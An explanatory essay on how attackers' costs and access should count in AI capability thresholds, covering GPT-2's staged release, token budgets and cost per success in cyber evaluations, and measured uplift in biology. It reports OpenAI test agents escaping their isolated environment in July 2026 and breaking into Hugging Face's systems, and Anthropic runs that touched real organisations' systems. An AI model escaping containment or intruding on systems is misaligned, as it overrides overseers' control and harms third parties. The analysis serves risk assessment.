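# Capability thresholds for withholding AI models: how attackers' costs and access should count

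## What a capability threshold is, and why an attacker's means matter

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer of an AI model must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. Developers' main concerns include help with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. Since 2023, several leading AI companies have published such thresholds. Setting a threshold is difficult because a model may be able to help with a catastrophic act that few people have the means to carry out. An attacker's means are the money, skill, materials, equipment and model access that a person or group can bring to such an act. Testing the model alone does not measure these means, so whoever sets a threshold has to decide how much weight to give them.

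OpenAI faced a small version of that decision in 2019, four years before it published any capability threshold.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with about a page of fairly coherent prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld it, along with the training code and dataset, and published a version about a twelfth of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fakery on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded in the same post that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit who would do so first and to gain time for discussion.

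In May it named the approach "staged release" and published a 355-million-parameter version, while sharing larger ones with outside research partners. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sorted the misusers OpenAI had in mind into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, motivated by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skills who could build a product such as a webspam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded groups, some of them state-sponsored, that pursue long-term aims. OpenAI monitored online communities used by the two lower tiers and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly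 in response to press coverage. These people understood little of the technology and showed no sign of having the resources or plans to act. By November, Solaiman and colleagues judged the threat from the lower tiers less immediate than OpenAI had first thought. They could say very little about the top tier, because such groups do not plan in public. The reassuring evidence therefore didn't cover the tier they believed had both the motive and the means for misuse.

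By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich made a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, new to language modelling, adapted another team's code and published the result. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing for one training run at about $50,000 and reported that their model predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets. Google provided the computing through a research programme, so they did not have to pay for it themselves. The cost of building a model is therefore a poor guide to who can build it when someone else may pay.

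When the full model came out in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not be aware of all threats. This was limited evidence, because the public had only had the smaller versions for most of that period. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-2's successor GPT-3, provides somewhat better evidence because it appeared half a year after the full release. OpenAI had still found no successful deployment by low- or mid-skilled actors. Professional threat analysts consulted by the company also saw no discernible change in the operations of advanced groups. They explained this partly by noting that nobody had convincingly shown that language models beat existing ways of producing text, so the models might not be worth a large investment.

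### What a threshold can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit, including capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might cap the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage. Any such probability already depends on attackers' means, because people who lack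 the means to cause the harm do not make it more likely.

In principle, then, the risk threshold looks like the right instrument, and Koessler and colleagues agree. But they note that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, whereas evaluators can test what a model does. They therefore recommend that companies set an acceptable level of risk, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set capability thresholds where the estimated risk would become too high. Companies would then decide mainly by the capability thresholds. They would consider the attacker's means when setting those thresholds and would not need to estimate them again for every model. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies used a cruder approach, mostly asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paying little attention to how likely that was.

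Compute thresholds apply to the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and an American executive order in force when Koessler and colleagues wrote used 10^26. They regard these figures as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but too crude to decide whether to release a model. The figures are also a poor guide to an attacker's budget because they reflect what the developer had to spend. An attacker who uses a finished model faces the inference cost, the cost of running it on a task, which can be very different from the training cost. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the trained model could write 100 pages using about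 0.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs a few cents. Hardware and failed attempts add to the cost. GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar subjects, so the expected cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) is higher than the cost of one attempt.

Uplift is how much using a model increases an attacker's chance of success, or the speed or scale of the harm. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools attackers already have, including other models. A spammer might get real uplift from GPT-2, but if the Brown students' copy provides just as much, OpenAI's release adds little marginal risk.

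The choice of baseline can greatly change how much capability a new model appears to add. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last gain as a reason to release the full model. But the 774-million-parameter version was available for comparison because OpenAI had published it three months earlier. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the full model's gain was 0.84 rather than 0.19, more than four times as large. If a developer always compares a new model with its own previous release, each gain can look negligible even when the total is large.

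How much of an attacker's means matters also depends on the terms on which people can use the model, called the release condition. Between them, GPT-2 and GPT-3 covered the main release conditions.

| Release condition | Who can use the model | What an attacker must get past | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The company's security | Full GPT-2, February 2019 |
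| Trusted access | Identified and vetted users | The vetting | Full GPT-2, shared with research partners from May 2019 |
| Public paid access | Anyone who pays | The price, and the developer's safeguards | GPT-3, through OpenAI's programming interface |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | The cost of hardware to run the model | Full GPT-2, November 2019 |

Trusted access has recently come back into use for the strongest models. In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations doing defensive security work, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a model under the first three conditions, but not after releasing its weights openly.

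### Three separate questions

When people argue about dangerous models, they often conflate three questions whose answers can vary independently: whether the model can do the task, whether a given attacker can afford and access the model, and whether that attacker can complete the steps the model cannot do.

Suppose a chef sells advice by telephone, and a caller wants to cook a banquet for two hundred guests. The chef may not know the dishes. If the chef does, the caller may still be unable to pay the fee, or the chef may take calls only from people in the trade. A caller who gets every instruction still needs ovens, ingredients and cooking skill. Testing the chef shows only whether the chef knows the dishes. If the fee halves, more callers can get advice, even though the chef knows no more than before. If a fully staffed kitchen becomes available to rent nearby, callers whom the chef could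 not help last year may now succeed. The chef can set the fee and choose the clients, but cannot control whether callers have access to a kitchen.

An AI developer can set the price of a model and vet its users, and it can tighten both if it gets worried. It doesn't have that control over laboratory equipment, pathogens or a network of social media accounts. GPT-2 could write passable propaganda, and by late 2019 anyone could download it, so the obstacle for a would-be propagandist was the remaining work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the example of a disinformation bot that makes sense 99 per cent of the time but still needs someone to read its output and catch the other 1 per cent, which limits how far the operation can grow.

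*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes that remaining work as a ladder leading to a gate. The gate opens when a harmful act becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the rungs are the things the actor needs, such as expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, personnel and access. Almost every actor has some of these already, and a state, a criminal organisation or a trained expert starts with part of the ladder built. AI can add some of the missing rungs by supplying information, writing code or finding out why a procedure failed. It does not add others, such as the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium, even if it can explain the process. The same model can therefore give a well-equipped laboratory everything it still lacks while leaving a novice far from able to carry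 out the act.

In this analogy, the height of the gate stands for difficulty, and CSIS says explicitly that it does not indicate how bad the outcome would be. That distinction helps prevent readers from treating a difficult attack as a minor one. A nuclear weapon, for example, is about as hard to obtain as anything an attacker might want, but its use would do great harm. The analogy has no scale for comparing a rung of money with a rung of laboratory skill. It also describes one actor at a time, whereas expected harm (the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm done by a success) also depends on how many people are trying.

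Discussions of attackers usually leave out the case where a model itself carries out the attack. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were already running on OpenAI's own computers, so no outsider had to pay for them or pass any vetting, and the price of public access could not have prevented the break-in.

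### Two ways to set the threshold wrongly

A threshold that ignores barriers may lead a developer to withhold a useful model for little gain in safety. Koessler and colleagues warn that disregarding likelihood can make capability thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Many researchers thought GPT-2 was such a case. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that critics saw no reason for the secrecy other than publicity. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told The Decoder that she doubted staged release was very useful when the work was so easy to replicate, though she allowed that it might set a useful precedent. Withholding also had drawbacks, since programmers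 were already using the smaller versions to complete code, and the Brown group argued that large language models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present, in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced.

The critics have a stronger case on replication than on misuse. The Brown students released their public copy roughly six months after the announcement, so OpenAI's caution could have delayed access by about six months at most. Forum posts can't show whether that delay prevented anything.

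A threshold that relies on barriers has the opposite weakness, because it may fail when those barriers fall. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who calculated in January 2026 that training a model to GPT-2's level had cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now cost him about $73. This is his own estimate, based on one composite benchmark score, and it covers training, whereas most attackers would care about inference. Even allowing generously for these limitations, a safety argument that depended on the 2019 price would not have lasted.

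Skill can stop being a barrier just as quickly, even if the model doesn't improve. Solaiman and colleagues pointed to the DeepFakes app and to LOIC, a tool for flooding websites with traffic, as programs with simple interfaces that let people carry out attacks without the skill to build such tools themselves. They expected someone eventually to make a similar tool for synthetic text but could not say when. If that had happened in 2020 and led to a surge in GPT-2 spam, OpenAI could not have recalled the weights.

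## What a harmful task costs an attacker

Attacks on computer systems are the easiest harmful acts to price. A model can carry out some of them from start to finish without materials or a laboratory, so running it may be most of the attacker's cost. Evaluators who test models on such tasks also pay to run them, but what they can learn from that cost depends on how long they let the model work.

### Token budgets and measured success

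In a typical cyber evaluation, the evaluators build an isolated computer system with a deliberate weakness and hide a short string of text, called a flag, behind it. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. The attempt succeeds if the model submits the flag and fails if the model gives up or uses up its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. Because the model usually rereads its earlier work at every turn, a long attempt can use millions of tokens even if the model writes fairly little.

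When a model reaches its budget, the evaluators record a failure, even if the model was a few commands from the flag. This used to make little difference, because most models lost track of what they were doing when given more time. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that this had changed. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study AISI ran with Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking ability. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the model's history so that a long attempt would fit within the amount of text the model can consider at once.

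AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as ones the models couldn't do.

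These long attempts were cheap. At AISI's limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few.

The study covers only cyber tasks. AISI notes that results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, suggest that the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software work. AISI and Irregular couldn't precisely separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them. Their samples showed the rise but were too small to establish the exact success rates.

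AISI later also tested models with large token budgets on software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that evaluators should report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. With 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, at the same reliability. But on the healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and hacking allows many such checks.

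The same research found that the number of tokens a task requires grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious attack is more likely to resemble a long task than a short one. Even a flattening curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* notes that a cap on turns or a time limit can also flatten it.

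 That 2026 paper adds that a score depends on how evaluators divide up the computation as well as on how much they allow.

### Expected cost per success

A success rate leaves out the price of an attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators also report the expected cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In one of Irregular's own challenges, which involved a program that used a cryptographic scheme incorrectly, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success took about 59 attempts and cost $224. In another, the model had to move between machines on a network and exploit a weakness that was already public. It succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. The success rate was more than twice as high as in the first challenge, but each success cost over four times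 as much, partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 turns instead of 100.

Failed attempts account for nearly all of this expense. Successful attempts cost only $2.87 on average in the first case and $7.15 in the second, because the model stops once it reaches the goal. Quoting those prices as the cost of an attack would understate it by factors of 78 and 135, respectively.

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many criminals can afford a few hundred dollars. That seems right for an attacker who can keep trying, though luck can make the actual cost very different from the average. If attempts at the cryptographic challenge are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 41 attempts, which cost about $156, but needs 175 attempts, or about $667, for a 95% chance.

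The estimates may also be imprecise. One success in 24 attempts gives a rate of 4.17%, which nearly matches Irregular's figure for the network challenge. If that figure rests on so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost of a success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Even 100 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. At $1 an attempt, a task that looks impossible might cost $33 per success. This is why Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up on a task.

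An invented example shows how the token budget affects the cost of a success. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million, the rate implied by AISI's average bill if every attempt uses all 50 million tokens. Suppose also that a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which are AISI's illustrative figures. An attempt at 2 million tokens costs $0.40, so a success costs $8 on average. An attempt at 50 million costs $10, so a success costs about $33. The other rows assume that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

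| Token budget | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | $0.24 | 1.0% | $23 |
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5.0% | $8 |
| 3 million | $0.60 | 8.1% | $7 |
| 10 million | $2.00 | 17.5% | $11 |
| 50 million | $10.00 | 30.0% | $33 |
| 100 million | $20.00 | 35.4% | $57 |

The cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts almost never work. It then rises, because doubling the budget doubles the price of an attempt but adds only about five percentage points to the success rate. AISI and Irregular found a similar dip in their data on difficult tasks. The example slightly overstates the cost of long attempts, since it charges successful ones for the full budget. If successful attempts used half the budget on average, a success at 50 million tokens would cost about $28, still more than three times the price at 2 million.

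Real prices show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, and capped how much a model could spend on each. With a cap of $0.80, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges at $1.03 per solution. With a cap of $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45 per solution. These figures imply that the additional solutions cost about $4.60 each.

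A stronger model can still cost less per solution. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges at $1.16 per solution, less than half the price of Claude Opus 4.8, which solved fewer. But Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that users can afford to run cheap models for longer, and that these sometimes overtake the leading ones. He says this didn't work six months earlier because the cheap models got lost on long tasks.

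The lowest price in the results of Kassianik and colleagues, $0.42 per solution for GPT-5.6 Sol, is misleading because the model refused 90.6% of attempts and solved only 9.4% of the challenges. Refusals cost almost nothing, so they barely affected the bill. An attacker couldn't buy a refused task at $0.42, and the test didn't measure what one would cost after getting past the safeguards.

### When repetition fails

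In the invented example, $10 buys either one long attempt with a 30% chance of success or 25 short ones. If the short attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance, at least one succeeds 72% of the time. But a model might also average 5% across a set of tasks because it always solves five in a hundred and never solves the other 95. Repeating a short attempt at one of those 95 would achieve nothing. Some of AISI's results look like this. For example, no model completed the 32-step simulated network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens.

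Where short attempts can succeed, starting again may eventually become better value than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two strategies on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Continuing helped throughout, but the gains slowed until fresh attempts improved results more per token. A sensible attacker would therefore use both strategies, so an evaluator who tests only one may overestimate the cost of an attack.

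An attacker can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately used 6.5 million tokens to find 21, or about 310,000 tokens per vulnerability, while agents that shared information used 27 million to find 266, or about 100,000 per vulnerability. The larger search used about half the tokens that AISI allows for one attempt, and it would cost about $540 even at a hundred times the price in the invented example. CyberScoop's own figures therefore don't support its remark that few people or organisations could pay for such research.

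The chance that a multi-step attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step. The security blogger lucavauda points out in *Failure got cheap* that if one step has no chance of success, no number of attempts will work. The example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that failed all 41 tests of whether it could run code of its choosing on a target, while leading models passed 20. The principle is sound, but 41 failures don't show that the chance is zero. They are compatible with a true success rate of about 7%, and at that rate repeated attempts would work.

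The risk of detection limits how many times an attacker can try, even when every step of the attack is possible. Suppose each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign. The attacker then has only about a 15% chance of getting in before being caught, however much money is left. Irregular accepts that expected cost per success is the wrong measure for such targets, and that the chance of succeeding within a few attempts may matter more. It considers expected cost per success most useful for attackers who try many systems, can retry freely and face few consequences for failure.

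Most published prices come from tests without active defenders. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks lack security features found in real ones, which makes them easier targets. Attacking a well-defended company could cost much more than the published prices, although a poorly defended company may be no harder to attack than the test networks.

### When an attack pays

Whether a criminal will spend $200 or $20,000 depends on the expected return. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of the decision:

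value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

An exploit is a technique that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something it shouldn't. The attacker imagined here is a competent criminal group that wants money and has limited funds and staff time. Much of the cost of an exploit is fixed, because someone has to understand a program before attacking it, however many users it has. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software. They also treat all their victims alike, because tailoring an attack to each person takes too much work.

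Language models could change both habits by reducing the labour. Obscure programs would become worth attacking, and a criminal could search each victim's files for whatever that victim would pay most to keep private. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the protection that would disappear. A company with 50 employees is safe from expert hackers today mainly because the hackers have better targets.

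Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported vulnerabilities in 54 cases, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity vulnerability. They judged this too expensive to be profitable, since companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of similar flaws. But an attacker would need to earn only 9 cents from each of 1,000 users to recover the $90, plus enough to pay someone to discard the 35 false reports. The researchers expected the attack to become profitable as models got cheaper.

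*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), published three months later, reports a much lower cost for a prototype. One complete run of an extortion program directed by a language model used 23,000 tokens and cost about $0.70. The paper argues that such programs would make small victims worth extorting. But a criminal's cost per ransom also depends on how many victims can be reached and how many of them pay. The cost of the run works out at about $30 per million tokens, 150 times the price in the invented example, so a token budget is only a rough guide to money unless the evaluators publish the prices too.

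*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's cost figures for a much stronger model. The researchers ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings for less than $20,000. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash affected machines. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the researchers stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Finding that flaw therefore cost closer to $20,000, while the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars.

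Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost roughly $10,000 and turned up a number of vulnerabilities. The researchers describe one 16-year-old flaw in detail and doubted that anyone could turn it into a working exploit. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans, other defences had kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. It did write working exploits for someone who already had an account on the machine. The cost of finding a flaw is therefore only part of the cost of an attack. lucavauda separately lists a working exploit for a known Linux flaw at under $2,000 and about a day's work.

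These figures may understate an attacker's costs because they cover only running the model, whereas Anthropic also employed experts who knew how to set up the search and judge the results. But Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had working ones by morning. Outsiders can't yet check most of these claims because Anthropic withheld the details of the vulnerabilities, over 99% of which were still unpatched when it published its account.

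If the figures are even roughly right, cost won't deter an organised criminal group from searching for vulnerabilities. A group that spends $20,000 and makes $10 from each victim needs 2,000 victims to break even. At the top of the market, according to lucavauda, one buyer offers up to $7 million for a complete set of exploits against an iPhone. Carlini's 2025 paper concentrated on obscure software, but cheaper searches also make the most valuable targets more attractive, provided the model can get through their defences.

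### Which budget to test at

Some evaluators would test a model at the highest budget that still improves its results. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers run dangerous-capability evaluations at the largest budget they will allow in deployment, and declare that budget. This has a clear advantage for models behind a paid interface, because the test covers what a customer can do. It isn't enough for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model chooses the budget. Even for a paid service, a limit on each request won't stop a customer from making thousands of requests.

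The main argument for testing models with high token budgets is that tokens are cheap. When $10 pays for 50 million tokens, a test that stops at 2 million misses attacks that most people could afford. A low score on such a test may also lead a developer to place a model below a capability threshold that it would exceed in a longer test.

The main objection is that a logarithmic curve has no obvious end. Doubling the budget again may always add a few points, so the evaluator has to choose where to stop. A result that requires $1 million of computing is relevant to a state but much less relevant to an ordinary criminal. High budgets also make it expensive to measure rare successes. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of the 78 cyber tasks in one of AISI's analyses would cost about $7,800. Detecting a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts per task, which would cost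 $234,000 in total.

Irregular would tie the cut-off to the money available to the relevant attackers, with a margin in case they have better tools than the evaluators. This makes the result easier to interpret, but someone must decide who the attackers are before the test begins. If the estimate of their money is too low, the test can't reveal the mistake.

Evaluators can use a test at a high budget to work out how often an attacker with less money would succeed. Kassianik and colleagues obtained their $0.80 result by taking attempts with a $2.10 cap and counting only the solutions that had cost $0.80 or less. The models didn't know their budgets, so they had no reason to work differently under the lower cap. Evaluators can't work out a richer attacker's success rate from a low-budget test, so the higher budget is the better choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, as long as they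 publish the whole curve of success rate against budget and its cost.

Low token budgets are still useful for comparing models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, but states that the limit understates what models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and expects that results would improve further with more.

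### Attackers whom cost does not stop

A state can pay for any of the searches described so far. lucavauda notes that North Korea is credited with stealing $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, enough for about 100,000 searches like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their 2025 paper because states already had the resources they needed and probably wouldn't get much uplift from the models of the time. The first reason still holds, but the second is harder to maintain now that Mythos Preview has found flaws that experts had missed for decades. For a state, the important questions are whether a model can do something its own staff can't, or do it much faster, and whether the state can obtain the model.

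Someone using a stolen account runs the model at the owner's expense, so even a poor attacker may have a large budget, limited only by the account's spending cap and the time before the owner or the developer notices. A $1,000 cap would cover 100 attempts at AISI's average price. If the account belongs to a vetted user, the thief may also gain access to functions the developer withholds from the public. A high price does little against this kind of attacker, but spending caps and monitoring for unusual use could help.

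A developer's own agents don't have to buy access either. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers, the programs that block harmful use, to measure what the models could do without them. lucavauda cites a record of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An attacker paying for each failure might have stopped, but the agents weren't paying. Nobody stood to profit from the break-in, so calculating when an exploit is profitable would have given no reason to expect it.

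The two companies bore the costs afterwards. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, including those for systems the agents hadn't touched. OpenAI's investigation used three million hours of processor time, which experts consulted by *Fortune* valued at between $4 million and $15 million.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving real organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. At $10 a run, a criminal would have spent about $470,000 per incident, and would probably have looked for a cheaper method. Anthropic was running the evaluations anyway, so the incidents added almost nothing to its costs. For a developer's own agents, the number of runs matters more than the price of each one, and thorough testing of dangerous capabilities requires more runs.

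## Materials, skill and the measured uplift in biology

In biology, unlike in hacking, money spent on a model buys advice rather than a finished attack. The attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, which a larger token budget doesn't provide.

Feedback is slower too, since a biologist may wait days for a result and use up materials with every failure. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. That success rate of about 5% is close to the 4.16% in Irregular's network challenge. But each genome tested required made-to-order DNA and laboratory work by experts, and an attempt at the challenge required only about $40 of computing.

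Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that basic kits for assembling and growing biological material sell online for a few hundred dollars. The skill to work out why a delicate experiment failed and correct the problem is harder to acquire, and according to the newspaper, nobody can learn it from a textbook alone.

### Stages that must all succeed

In broad terms, a biological attack has four stages: planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and delivery. As in a multi-step cyberattack, the probability of success is a product:

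P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the probability of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, so the rule holds even if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for attacks on computer systems.

Sometimes an attacker can complete a stage by either of two routes. If the routes have probabilities a and b and are independent, the probability of completing the stage is:

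p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In this invented example, two attackers are equally bad at planning. A model raises each attacker's chance of completing the planning stage from 0.3 to 0.9 and has no other effect.

| Attacker | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Delivery | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly equipped, without the model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| Poorly equipped, with the model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
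| Well equipped, without the model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Well equipped, with the model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

The model triples both attackers' chances of success, but the poorly equipped attacker gains about a tenth of a percentage point and the well-equipped one gains 31 points. Helping one well-equipped attacker adds as many expected successes as helping 256 poorly equipped ones. Knowing that a model triples the chance of success is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know the original chance.

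Good equipment alone doesn't produce the large gain. If the well-equipped attacker already had expert planners and a 0.9 chance of passing the first stage, even perfect advice would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.46 to 0.51. The attacker who gains most has nearly everything except what the model supplies. This could be a trained scientist from a neighbouring field. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that such people may use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

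A model can also help by suggesting another route. Suppose it tells the poorly equipped attacker about a second, independent way of obtaining materials, which also has a 0.1 chance of working. The chance of obtaining materials rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and the chance of overall success nearly doubles, from 0.0018 to 0.0034, although neither route has become easier.

### What novices can write

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a study of the planning stage, in which non-experts tried to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also grades protocols written by models alone, on a scale where a score below five out of 10 means that an essential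 component is missing. It has checked this scoring by trying out selected protocols in a laboratory.

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the model group would have done so, a rate 2.7 times as high. If 60% of the internet group had written one, the model group's rate would be 88%, only about 1.5 times as high.

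Other written tests also show large gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. But people using a model can do worse than a model working alone. On a test of virology troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. Part of the gap between novices and models may come from comparing different models. The rest seems to come from novices asking the wrong questions or failing to recognise a good answer.

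### What novices can do in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of large language model (LLM) assistance at the laboratory stage. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease.

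The researchers assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Nobody received a protocol or training in laboratory technique, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

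Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The model group succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days earlier, although the difference in success rate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

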